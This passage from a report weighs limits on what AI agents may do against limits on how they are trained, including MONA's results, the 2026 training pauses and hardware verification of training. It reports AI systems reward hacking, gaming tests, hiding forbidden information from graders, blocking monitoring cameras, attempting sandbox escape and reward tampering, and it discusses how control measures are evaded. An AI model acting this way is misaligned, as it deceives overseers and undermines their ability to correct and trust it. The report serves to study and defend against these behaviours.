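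A fair test would use the same amount of computing power on both copies, for example by training the second to imitate good human work. A developer that gave up outcome rewards would use its computing power for something else, so comparing against an untrained copy overstates what the developer would lose.

### More ability or more reliability?

OpenAI's o1 (2024) and DeepSeek's R1 (2025) made this kind of training well known. Both are reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. Many researchers believed that the training taught models new ways of reasoning, as it had taught Go programs new strategies.

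*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested this belief by comparing models before and after the training. It measured pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, while pass@256 is closer to the share of problems the model can solve at all.

The trained models solved more problems when given a single attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved around 9% more of the problems than its trained counterpart when each had 128 attempts. In another run, training raised the share of training problems solved in one attempt from 26.1% to 42.5%, but lowered the share solved within 256 attempts.

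An invented example with two problems shows how both can happen at once.

| | Chance of solving A | Chance of solving B | Average, one attempt | Average, 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 20% | 2% | 11% | Almost 100% |
| Trained model | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

Training has made the model much more reliable on problem A, but it has also stopped trying the approach that occasionally solved problem B.

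A model given hundreds of attempts might also reach a correct answer by luck. To check for this, the researchers read the reasoning on the hardest problems that the models had solved in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions. The base model had produced valid reasoning at least once for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of its 25, so luck doesn't explain the result on GSM8K.

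The study is a limited guide to what a frontier developer would lose. Its largest models had 32 billion parameters, and none of them worked as agents over many turns. In one coding comparison, the starting model had already learned from R1's answers, so it had benefited indirectly from outcome-based training. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that larger-scale training or interaction with an environment might produce new abilities. Researchers still disagreed in June 2026, when *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) claimed in its title that reinforcement learning can take models beyond the base model.

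Yue and colleagues also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked answers, did extend what a small model could solve. A developer that gave up outcome-based training could therefore recover some of the lost capability by training on answers from a rival's model. It would then lose less by acting alone than if the whole industry adopted the same restriction. The restriction might also achieve less, because the rival's answers could pass on some of the habits it was meant to prevent.

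### What reliability is worth to an agent

If the training mostly adds reliability, a developer can replace part of it with repeated attempts. In the run where accuracy rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, two attempts by the untrained model would solve

$$1-(1-0.261)^2 \approx 45\%$$

of the problems if all were equally hard. Real problems vary, so it would need more attempts than this, and each one uses computing power.

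Someone or something also has to pick out the correct attempt. Automated tests can often do this for code, but a lawyer would have to read several drafts of a contract to find the sound one. An agent also can't make 256 attempts at updating a live shop, because each attempt would take effect immediately. Repeated attempts are therefore a reasonable substitute when the agent works in an isolated copy with good tests, but a poor one when checking takes expert time or actions have immediate effects.

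Small gains in reliability also add up over a long job. Suppose a job takes 60 actions, all of which must succeed, and errors are independent. An agent that gets each action right 99% of the time finishes 55% of its jobs, and one that gets each right 99.5% of the time finishes 74%. The difference may be smaller in practice because real agents can notice and repair some of their mistakes, but a company that leaves agents unsupervised would probably pay a lot for the more reliable one.

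The best evidence on long tasks in 2026 comes from finished models, so it shows what the whole training process can produce. OpenAI reports that Astra found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and turned them into a working chain of attacks, and that it developed exploits with far fewer tokens than GPT-5.6 Sol. If Gwern is right that systems learn faster by choosing their own actions, outcome-based training should improve agents more than it improved Yue and colleagues' models, which answered one question at a time.

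OpenAI could test this by saving a copy of a model before reinforcement learning, training the copy to imitate successful work, and giving the same long jobs to it and the model trained with reinforcement learning. It could then compare how many acceptable jobs each completes per hour of human checking.

### How MONA replaces foresight with approval

At each step, in a situation $s$, MONA, the Google DeepMind method introduced earlier, favours the action $a$ with the highest value of

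$$r^I(s,a)+r^A(s,a)$$

where $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action helps with the rest of the task. The rewards for later steps don't appear.

Suppose the agent in the payment-library job earns 1 point at the end if all tests pass. They pass 70% of the time if it converts the amounts to cents, and every time if it deletes the failing test. Ordinary reinforcement learning favours the deletion because its expected reward is 1, compared with 0.7 for the conversion. With MONA, neither action earns an immediate reward, so training depends on the overseer's approval. If the overseer gives the conversion 0.8 and the deletion 0.1, training favours the conversion.

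A step ends when the model receives a reward or a response from its environment, so an entire answer to a mathematics problem can count as one step. A developer using MONA could still reward the model for getting that answer right, which would preserve much of the training that Yue and colleagues studied. MONA would mainly restrict training over many turns, which their experiments didn't cover.

In an interview with Filan (2025), David Lindner, one of MONA's developers, calls the usual way of training chatbots on human feedback "kind of MONA already", because developers typically optimise a single response. For an agent, he imagines judging its approach after an hour instead of its results after a day.

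### MONA's results and the performance lost

Farquhar and colleagues tested MONA in three settings built to invite cheating. Two used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash and had two steps each. The third was a small grid world, which allowed longer sequences of actions.

| Setting | Intended behaviour | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Write ten thorough tests, then code that passes them | Wrote easy tests, then code that often failed better ones | Scored lower on its own tests and higher on independent ones |
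| Loan decisions | Summarise an application without the applicant's nationality, then decide from the summary | Hid the nationality in the wording and used it | Got about the best score possible without nationality |
| Boxes on a grid | Push one box into a hole watched by a camera | Blocked the camera and pushed in two | Pushed in one |

The loan setting shows why a lower score can be misleading. The researchers designed the data so that nationality predicted the correct decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. An agent that obeyed the developer's rule against using nationality had to score lower than one that broke it, which is why MONA lost points there.

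In the grid world, a neural network trained in the ordinary way cheated in 91.5% of cases and behaved as intended in 7.7%. A network trained with MONA and an ideal overseer never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9% of cases. Farquhar and colleagues released the data behind these figures, and Heath (2026) re-examined it in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*.

None of the three settings measures what MONA would lose when the reward is accurate. Farquhar and colleagues illustrate such a loss with Move 37, a winning move by AlphaGo that experts at first took for a blunder and that an overseer would probably not have approved. In a drug-discovery project with a reliable laboratory test, some of the most valuable strategies might look equally odd.

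Two mathematical results limit how much reward MONA can lose. If the overseer can perfectly judge each action's future value, MONA finds the best possible strategy. If the overseer instead judges how well a particular expert would do after each action, MONA earns at least as much reward as that expert. Both results assume perfect optimisation, and neither measures how far a typical overseer falls short of the ideal.

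Planning further ahead may not even improve results. Suppose one path gives rewards of 1, −10 and 100, and another gives −1, 10 and −100. A model that looks one step ahead takes the first path and ends with 91. A model that looks two steps ahead compares −9 with 9, takes the second path and ends with −91. A model that looks three steps ahead takes the first path again. Farquhar and colleagues use a case like this to explain why they can't prove a general rule linking the planning horizon to performance. Developers would have to measure how much performance a shorter horizon loses on each kind of task.

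### Does MONA still work with an imperfect overseer?

Random errors in the approval did surprisingly little damage in the grid world. When Farquhar and colleagues added noise, they could still find planning horizons that were long enough to complete the task but too short to make cheating worthwhile. Lindner recalls a workable range of roughly 5 to 15 steps. He expects consistent bias to cause more trouble than noise, since an overseer who always misjudges the same kind of action would teach the model to repeat that kind of action.

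The cheating returned when approval was based on results. In one version of the loan experiment, a frozen copy of the model made a decision from each summary, and approval depended on whether that decision was right. The model learned to hint at nationality through the summary's tone. Approval is harder to automate when it can't be based on results.

Heath tried to automate approval with an overseer trained on examples. One classifier estimated the chance that an action was part of the intended behaviour, another estimated the chance that it was part of cheating, and the reward was the first estimate minus the second. In the best run, the agent never cheated, but it behaved as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under ideal approval.

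That drop shouldn't count as an effect of MONA. Heath trained the agent for only 1,536 steps in that run, compared with about a million in the original work, and attributes the result to too little training. An agent that has barely learned the task has also had little chance to learn to cheat. The experiment leaves open whether a learned overseer could achieve both good performance and safety with enough training.

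Lindner said in June 2025 that his team had hoped for a realistic demonstration but hadn't achieved one. They began with more complex coding tasks, but the models of the time explored too poorly for reinforcement learning to work. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended against using MONA on the systems of the time, because they thought monitoring and fixing bad behaviour was still enough. They gave that advice before the breaches of 2026, though MONA might not have prevented those.

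### Rewards for reasoning steps

A developer can also reward a model for sound steps without shortening its planning horizon. In this method, called process supervision, a grader scores each line of working or each action, and training maximises the total score. This discourages the faulty reasoning that Uesato and colleagues found behind some correct answers.

The labels can be expensive, and their cost depends heavily on how hard each step is to judge. In a hypothetical case, a developer trains an agent on 100,000 runs of 60 steps each. If a person takes 20 seconds to judge a step, judging all six million steps takes about 33,000 hours, or $1.7 million at $50 an hour, which a large AI company could afford. If each step instead takes an expert five minutes at $150 an hour, the total is $75 million. A program that checks only the final result can grade all 100,000 runs with no human time.

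MONA needs similar judgements. It may offset some of their cost, because Lindner's team found in some experiments that approving good first steps helped the model explore more efficiently. Lindner still says the feedback is expensive and the overall efficiency is unsettled.

One way to avoid human labels is to have the model continue from each step several times and score the step by how often it succeeds. Eight continuations from every step of a 60-step job would require about as much computing as 236 extra full runs. The labels would also depend on the final outcome again, so a step would score well whenever it led to a high-scoring result, including through cheating. Farquhar and colleagues rule out such labels in MONA for this reason.

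Human or AI judgements of each step may not prevent cheating either, if training still adds up the rewards over the whole task. In the programming and loan experiments, Farquhar and colleagues also trained models with ordinary reinforcement learning, using the same step rewards as MONA, and the models cheated in both. In one loan run, they accidentally reversed a step reward, so the model gained points for mentioning nationality instead of losing them. It still hid nationality in the wording, which suggests that this reward had little influence on what it learned.

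Lindner says that when developers talk about process supervision for reasoning models, they now usually mean this version, in which the model still optimises the sum. This can improve the quality of the model's working, but it is a much weaker restriction than MONA because the model can still gain from setting up a later reward.

In their 2026 accounts, OpenAI describes improving the models that assign rewards, and Anthropic describes repairing its training tasks. Neither company describes replacing outcome rewards with step rewards or MONA in a leading model, so how much performance such a model would lose is unknown.

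### The training pauses of August 2026

Both companies stopped some outcome-based training for a while. After the Hugging Face breach in July, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. It held its largest planned run longer, until August 28, when new security and safety requirements were in place. Some smaller experimental runs were still on hold on September 1.

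While OpenAI held back its larger training runs, it continued smaller-scale training and evaluations, other research, and work on products for customers, Fortune reported. The larger runs were for future versions of Astra. OpenAI released Astra itself on September 3, six days after restarting the largest run, so customers could buy the new model before that run had contributed much, if anything.

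Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a narrower pause. For several weeks the company stopped using its higher-risk training environments (the simulated tasks in which a model acts and receives rewards) on unreleased models. Meanwhile, it built a classifier to detect attempts to escape a test environment. By August 31 most reinforcement learning had resumed, but some environments still needed manual review or an updated classifier.

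These pauses are weak evidence of how much a permanent limit would set a developer back. A developer that resumes training can still get the gains later, but one that gives up the method falls further behind each week. If reinforcement learning improves models at a steady rate and nothing replaces it, a developer that goes a year without it loses 26 times as much progress as one that stops for two weeks. Better alternatives would reduce the loss, though it could hurt the developer more if rivals were improving faster.

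The companies also chose which training to pause. Anthropic paused the training environments it considered most dangerous and kept or quickly restored the rest. A permanent ban would also cover training on ordinary programming or mathematics, where the gains may be large and the risks smaller. Even a full account of what the companies lost by pausing would therefore not give the average weekly loss from banning the method.

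The decision to resume is more informative, because OpenAI presumably valued continued training at more than it had to spend on extra security and monitoring. That spending is a rough lower limit on what OpenAI thought it would lose by stopping for good, although the company hasn't published the figures and needed some of the security for other work anyway.

Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, argued that pacing means taking enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, whether a company does so by choice or because it has to. A pause of that kind ends when the repairs are finished, but no repair ends a permanent restriction, so the pressure to lift it would continue after the incident that prompted it had faded from attention.

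### Repairing rewards instead of removing them

Fortune (2026) reports that both companies said their reinforcement learning environments were a source of the problem. A developer might therefore give up less by keeping outcome-based training but excluding tasks that reward cheating.

Anthropic was already trying to limit how it trained its models before the July incidents. In February it discarded three days of Claude Mythos Preview's training after finding signs of reward hacking. The model had begun addressing notes to "the reviewer" on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to earn a reward meant to encourage honesty, so rewarding a quality that seems good can also lead to cheating.

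In April, Anthropic stopped changes to its production environments for about a month while it rebuilt the system and rechecked the environments. It flagged over 10% of them for problems such as reward hacking or broken tasks, and put those back only after repairs. The pause delayed new training tasks but didn't require Anthropic to give up outcome rewards.

To study what flawed rewards do, Anthropic trained a large Claude model on 80 real environments that had proved hackable. In simulated tests, it tried to break out of its sandbox, attacked other systems, tampered with its own reward and gave advice on biological weapons to satisfy a grader. The same model before this training didn't misbehave to the same degree, and neither did several of the company's public models.

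This experiment measures harm with the same before-and-after comparison that would be needed to measure performance. It suggests that much of the danger comes from rewarding cheating, since the public models had also gone through reinforcement learning. Removing the tasks that reward cheating could then provide much of the safety benefit while preserving most of the performance. But Anthropic ran the experiment on its own models, and another AI simulated all the tool results.

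Repair also depends on finding the flaws. Anthropic's staff dismissed correct flags that its automated monitors had raised on some environments, and other flaws went undetected. The company suspects these gaps contributed to the July incidents. The main argument for banning outcome rewards, despite the ban's greater drawbacks, is that it wouldn't depend on catching every bad task.

### One training run serves many products

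OpenAI offers Astra in ChatGPT, in Codex and through its API. Someone who asks it to explain a contract clause uses the same trained model as a company that leaves it programming overnight. If a training restriction makes the model worse at reasoning, the person asking about the contract also gets a worse answer, even though they gave the model no autonomy.

Suppose customers give a model 100 jobs, and a person closely supervises 90 of them. A training restriction lowers the model's success rate from 80% to 72% on supervised and unsupervised jobs alike. Customers lose eight successful jobs, about seven of them supervised. Failures rise from 20 to 28, so people have 40% more failed work to catch or redo. Most of this extra work is in jobs where human supervision may already have been adequate.

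The loss would vary by product. A limit on training over many turns might barely affect short chat replies but do more harm to long programming jobs. A ban on all outcome rewards would also affect the reasoning that models use to answer a single hard question.

A developer could reduce the spread by training two versions from the same base model, a restricted one for unsupervised agents and an unrestricted one for supervised work. It would then have to pay to train, test and maintain a second version. A customer who wanted better performance could still try to use the unrestricted version without supervision.

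The benefits of safer training also spread across products. OpenAI created tests in which a model could attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a difficult task. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of the tests designed to resemble the original benchmark, while Astra never did. OpenAI credits Astra's better behaviour to several changes, including more careful grading during reinforcement learning. Astra was also the more capable model, so changes to training can improve safety without an obvious loss of quality. Problems with the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra suggest that the improvement may not last.

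## Which kind of limit is cheaper to keep in place?

Approval prompts are easy to add, but they may cost more to keep in place than a training restriction because users often turn them off. Users can't remove a training restriction, though it may weaken the model for everyone.

### Five points of comparison

| | Affordance restriction | Training restriction |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The people who use and review the restricted agent | The developer, and every customer who gets a weaker model |
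| When they pay | On each job, for as long as the limit lasts | During training, then on each job the model does worse |
| How to reverse it | Change a setting or grant access | Train the model again, at least in part |
| Who can remove it | Users, administrators, and whoever writes the agent's software | The developer, and anyone with a copy of the model |
| What outsiders can verify | How a product behaves in tests, but not each customer's settings | Little from the finished model, so they need training records or monitoring of the chips |

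Easy reversal helps when a limit turns out to be too strict. A company that has seen an agent complete 500 database updates without an error can let it make the next ones on its own, and withdraw that permission after the first bad update. A developer that restricted training too much has to train again to find out whether a looser restriction is safe. But easy reversal also lets a manager with a deadline remove a limit that was right.

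When many customers can each remove a limit, it is more likely that someone will, but each removal affects only one customer. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 customers each independently have a 1% chance of removing an affordance restriction in a given year, while a single developer has a 10% chance of dropping a training restriction. The chance that every customer keeps the affordance restriction is $0.99^{1000}$, or about 0.004%, compared with a 90% chance that the developer keeps the training restriction. Yet on average only 1% of customers end up with an unrestricted agent under the affordance restriction, compared with 10% under the training restriction, because the developer's decision affects every customer at once.

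The training restriction is therefore the better choice in this example if one unrestricted agent could do unacceptable harm. If harm instead grows in proportion to the number of unrestricted agents, the affordance restriction is better, even though it will almost certainly fail somewhere.

### Open weights, custom software and internal use

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, so that anyone can run it on their own machines. The developer's approval prompts and blocked tools don't come with the weights, so whoever runs the model decides what it may do.

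A training restriction comes with the weights, but people can get around it. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), an overview from Yoshua Bengio's AI safety organisation LawZero, explains that a model trained only to predict human text has no goals of its own as a predictor. People can easily give it goals through further training, or just through the software they build around it.

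How well a training restriction on an open model holds probably depends on what the model didn't learn. A programmer can quickly write a loop that gives a model a goal and tools, but restoring a skill that the model would have gained from millions of rewarded attempts requires tasks, grading and computing power. The restriction should therefore do more to stop people from adding difficult skills than from using the model as an agent.

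Customers who use a model through an API don't have its weights, so they can't undo its training on their own. But they write the software that executes the model's tool calls, and the model's developer can't make that software wait for a person's approval. The developer can, though, monitor requests and cut off customers who break its terms.

The EU AI Act leaves a similar gap. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it requires providers of high-risk systems to design them for human oversight and to specify how to oversee them. The companies that deploy these systems are closest to an agent's actions but have a less demanding duty. They must assign competent people to oversee the systems, but the Act doesn't clearly require them to implement the measures the provider specified.

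Customers and other outsiders see little of how developers use agents themselves. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) predicts that companies will deploy their most advanced AI systems internally first. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, describe how these internal systems can differ from the products customers buy. Staff often use "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request. Internal agents may also be able to read private code, change experimental code and start training runs.

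A restriction trained into a model is much less durable inside the company that developed it, because the company has the weights, chips and staff to train another version without it. An agent that can start training runs could even help remove the restriction from its successor, so limiting that agent's access helps keep the restriction in place.

Kwon and Casper found gaps in all four legal frameworks they examined. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act cover internal use and require quarterly summaries of it, but neither provides an independent way to verify what companies report. The enforcement powers in a proposed US federal law would apply only once a company released a system externally.

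### How the costs change as agents improve

The earlier model of review costs describes a single moment. The following illustrative calculation shows how costs could change as agents get faster and more capable.

Suppose a job takes ten hours, of which one is human review, and the review never gets faster. By Amdahl's law, output then rises 5.3 times instead of 10 with an agent ten times as fast, and 9.2 times instead of 100 with one a hundred times as fast. In general, for an agent $k$ times as fast, slow review reduces output by a factor of

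$$0.1k + 0.9$$

A training limit can behave quite differently. Suppose ability doubles every four months, and the limit puts a developer eight months behind its rivals. Its models are always two doublings behind, so they have a quarter of the ability, however much time passes:

$$2^{8/4} = 4$$

But if the limit slows growth, so that ability doubles every five months instead of every four, the gap after $t$ months is

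$$2^{t/4 - t/5} = 2^{t/20}$$

The table assumes that the agent's speed also doubles every four months. A value of 1 means no loss.

| Months from now | Agent's speed | Output lost to fixed review | Ability lost to a fixed lag | Ability lost to slower growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| 12 | 8× | 1.7 | 4 | 1.5 |
| 24 | 64× | 7.3 | 4 | 2.3 |
| 36 | 512× | 52 | 4 | 3.5 |
| 48 | 4,096× | 410 | 4 | 5.3 |

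The last rows aren't forecasts, since agents may not keep speeding up at this rate. The review column measures output while the other two measure ability, so it can't be compared with them directly. A model with a quarter of the ability may do a simple job just as well and fail a hard one completely. The two training columns can be compared with each other, and slower growth becomes the worse of the two after 40 months.

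Companies can reduce the loss from review by letting the agent start the next job while a person reviews the last one. In the example, that allows one finished job an hour at either speed, which is ten times the original output. To reach a hundred times, the company would need ten reviewers. Each job would still need an hour of a person's time, so as the agent's work gets cheaper, review could become most of the cost.

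### Do scope limits and automated checks avoid the growing loss?

If the whole job fits within a scope limit, the agent can work at full speed, however fast it becomes. Some of that speed is lost if a person has to do the part that the agent can't reach. Suppose that part takes 12 minutes of the original ten hours, and nobody reviews the rest. Output then rises 8.5-fold with an agent ten times as fast and 34-fold with one a hundred times as fast, and it can never rise more than 50-fold.

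This is much better than a ceiling of ten, but the example leaves out review. An agent working in an isolated copy of the shop's code still hands its changes to a person for review, which limits output as before. A scope limit therefore avoids the growing loss only when the harm it prevents is the main reason for the review.

Automated checks can speed up along with the agent. If monitoring always takes the same share of computing power, the share of output lost also stays the same. However, people still have to deal with some of the alarms.

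In jobs like the earlier 30-minute one, Claude Code's automated check would wrongly block an action about once every four jobs. If a person has to resolve each block and takes 38.6 seconds, that adds about nine seconds per job on average, and output could rise as much as 195-fold before human attention became the limit. If the agent also waits ten minutes for someone to notice, the ceiling falls to about 13-fold, unless other agents keep working in the meantime. The agent doesn't have to wait if it can work around the block.

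Automated checks can therefore avoid most of the growing loss of time, if a person rarely has to step in. But total harm can still grow with the number of actions, and it may exceed what a company can tolerate even if the harm per job stays the same.

### The case for limiting what agents may do

Affordance restrictions can be cheap because people can fit them to the task. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) proposes building AI as a collection of services that each do a bounded task, instead of one general agent with broad goals. A translation service needs no payment credentials, so withholding them costs nothing. Drexler also expects developers to remove activities unrelated to the task because those activities waste resources, in which case the limit would support the developer's commercial interest.

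Drexler was writing mainly about safety and how AI will develop. The argument that affordance restrictions are also cheaper to keep is this report's inference from his proposal and the earlier evidence. These restrictions leave the model's ability intact for the people who supervise it, and companies can relax them one at a time as an agent proves reliable.

Drexler's account of human involvement suggests that affordance restrictions will stay inexpensive if they don't require people to take part in the process. He says that participating in a process can delay it, but that people can set its goals and monitor it from outside without slowing it down. By this reasoning, a company could replace approval prompts with scope limits and monitoring and still keep people in charge. However, Drexler is writing about basic AI research, and he says that applications that act directly on the world raise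 different concerns. A monitor outside the process may notice an irreversible payment only after it has gone through.

Drexler also doubts that competition will force people to give up their most important decisions. He expects AI to take control in missile defence and financial trading, where speed matters. Strategic decisions usually allow more time, and an AI that can make an excellent decision can instead suggest excellent options for a person to choose from. Claude Code users rejected plans far more often than single actions, which fits this distinction.

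This case has two weaknesses. First, many customers want one agent to do a whole job across several systems, so they have a reason to widen its access each time it reaches a limit. Second, people can keep the final decision but have little control over it. Drexler himself warns that competition can reward AI advice that appeals to people over advice that is good for them.

### The case for limiting training

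Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist, wants to build a model that predicts but has no goals. His proposed Scientist AI would estimate the probability that a statement is true, such as that a certain action will cause harm. Its training would never reward it for the consequences of its answers. Fornasiere and colleagues say this rules out standard reinforcement learning, and they call the training signal myopic. MONA's training is also myopic.

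LawZero's argument is about safety, and the argument about upkeep is again a reconstruction. Once a training restriction is in place, nobody has to maintain it for every new tool or customer. Removing it involves more people who might object than changing a setting does. The restriction would also still apply if a customer's software failed to limit the agent.

But LawZero's design relies on more than training. Fornasiere and colleagues treat agency as a combination of affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence, and they limit the first two. They expect that access to the Scientist AI will need to be restricted and regulated. They suggest that the public could be allowed to ask only factual questions, excluding any about what an agent would do, and that another copy of the model could filter out dangerous requests.

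*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) explains why those access limits matter. It argues formally that training is unlikely to produce a predictor that causes serious harm when deployed with a guard. The argument assumes, among other things, that dangerous predictors are rare among those that training could produce. The guarantees cover goals that arise within the predictor, but don't prevent someone from using it as part of an agent.

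In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Bengio describes how to turn a predictor into an agent. A program can ask the predictor how likely each action is to achieve the user's goal safely, then take the best one. LawZero hopes to build such an agent while keeping the safety guarantees. But other people could build one that doesn't check for safety, so limiting a system to prediction is easier to get around than it first appears.

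Bengio estimates that training a full-scale Scientist AI from scratch would cost billions of dollars, while LawZero had raised about $35 million from philanthropy and was negotiating with governments for more. Retraining an existing model would be much cheaper but would lose the mathematical guarantee. LawZero also plans to train small models from scratch and compare them with ordinary models of the same size trained on the same data.

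A drop in benchmark scores after LawZero's retraining might not reflect a real loss of ability. Bengio says that most of the open-weight models his team tested scored lower after a little further training on any data. He suspects that their developers had trained them too closely to the benchmarks.

The main disagreement about competitiveness is whether a model like this would fall behind by a fixed amount or by more each year. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI*, a critique, predicts that LawZero will always be behind developers who let their models explore, because a model can't work out what causes what without taking actions or making assumptions about causes. If exploration also makes each generation of models better at learning, the gap would keep growing.

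Bengio expects the Scientist AI to be more capable than an ordinary model trained on the same data with the same computing power, because he thinks learning about causes will help it deal with unfamiliar situations. It could also learn from records of what other agents did and what happened next, without acting itself. If the best records came from rivals' agents, LawZero would have to wait for them, and that delay would be more like a fixed lag. Nobody has trained a full-scale version, so there is no direct evidence for either prediction.

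Competition has already shaped LawZero's plans. Bengio is prioritizing a predictor that checks the actions of ordinary agents, because companies are more likely to adopt an addition to their systems than a new training method. He says the obstacle is attention as well as money. *AI Safety* (2026) also treats the two approaches as complementary. In its example, an agent proposes to deploy a software patch, the predictor forecasts the likely consequences, and operational controls outside the model add further protection.

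This arrangement avoids much of the loss from a training restriction, because only the checking model has to go without outcome-based training and the agent keeps its full ability. But a customer who can remove other automated checks can remove this one too, so the arrangement lacks the main advantage of a training restriction.

### The case that neither limit lasts alone

Both arguments so far assume that a company can keep a limit if it is cheap enough. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that countries may refuse to restrict their own AI if they can't trust others to do the same. They cite signs that US and Chinese lawmakers were backing away from more ambitious rules because they feared falling behind. Bengio sees the same problem among companies. According to Fortune (2026), he says that many leaders of major AI companies share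 his concerns, but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic believe they have to stay at the frontier to do anything positive with AI.

These sources are mainly about frontier development, and this report extends their argument to approval prompts. In the review example, a company that keeps slow reviews while its rivals drop them eventually produces a small fraction of what they do. A fixed lag in ability can also be unsustainable if customers always buy the best model. If every company accepts the same limit, customers still get less work done, but no company loses business to a less careful rival.

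However, some limits can last without an agreement. A bank that has to repay customers for mistaken transfers has a reason to cap what its agents can spend, even if other banks don't. A cheap scope limit that protects the company paying for it should survive competition better than a review that mainly protects other people. The case for an agreement is therefore strongest for slow human review and for training limits that reduce the rate of progress.

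### Verifying limits on training

An agreement helps only if each side can check whether the others are complying. One way to check is to detect training by its physical effects. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used an electric current probe to record 930 five-second traces of graphics chips at work. They could tell training from inference (running a finished model) and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models their detector had not seen before. The step in which training updates the model was especially easy to recognise.

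They then tried four ways of disguising training as inference. A detector prepared for this kind of evasion, but not for the particular method used, caught at least 99% of the disguised training for three of the four methods.

A monitor that classified each device's activity every five seconds with 97% accuracy would still make about 500 errors per device per day, so inspectors would have to combine many readings before accusing anyone. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) combines readings from a power meter outside the chip, using a statistical test that stays valid however long it runs. During long training runs, the test caught most attempts at concealment within a day. The only tactic that weakened the test was varying the amount of real work in each training step.

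Chips' built-in sensors may also be enough to detect hidden training. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) used readings that are always available and don't slow the chips down. Its data covered 93 training workloads (59 of them disguised), 40 inference workloads and 19 workloads unrelated to machine learning. According to the paper, inspectors would need this ability to enforce a proposed agreement that restricts large training runs but allows inference.

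These methods can show that someone is training a model, but inspectors enforcing a ban on outcome-based reinforcement learning would also need to know what the training rewarded. Reinforcement learning may also be harder to detect, because the model has to attempt each task before it can earn a reward, and those attempts are inference.

Inspectors could learn more from a training transcript, which includes the data, the code and saved copies of the model. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that a developer first hand over digital fingerprints of its transcript, which would reveal any later changes. Inspectors could then check the transcript against the rules on computers they trust. The developer would have to pause training to save copies of the model and store them until inspection, and each copy might take up terabytes. The inspectors would need computing power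 for their checks.

A dishonest developer might forge the transcript. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) offered checks against every forgery method published at the time, but described the checks as not provably robust. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) still listed protection against easily made false proofs of training as unsolved.

### Verifying limits on deployment

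Anyone can install a coding agent and see whether it asks before deleting a file. Checking that thousands of customers have kept that setting on is much harder, because each one can change it at any time. Large training runs happen in relatively few places, so inspectors have fewer sites to check, but it is hard to see what behavior the training rewards.

Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose a device that could verify both kinds of limit in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025). They would seal each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor that monitors what goes in and out. The device could confirm which training techniques a developer used, or block risky kinds of training above a low limit on computing power. It could also restrict a model to approved chips with certain safeguards in place.

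Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is feasible, but they say several technical problems remain and early versions may be less secure. Even a perfect version could confirm only that the software asked for a person's approval before each payment, not that the person read the request.

Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification. Three use technology: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, and sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) are more hopeful about the near term because physical inspections of data centres can often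 substitute for technology that isn't ready.

The six layers are meant for activities that use thousands of AI chips for several months. They would miss a small company that removes its agent's spending cap, or a programmer who gives an open-weight model new goals on a few machines. An international agreement could therefore limit large training runs long before it could limit how every customer uses an agent.

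The methods that rely on people need the least preparation and may be particularly useful for agents inside AI companies. An employee could report a training run that broke the rules or an agent with more access than the company had declared. Baker and colleagues caution that it is unclear how well whistleblower programmes work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are to the company.
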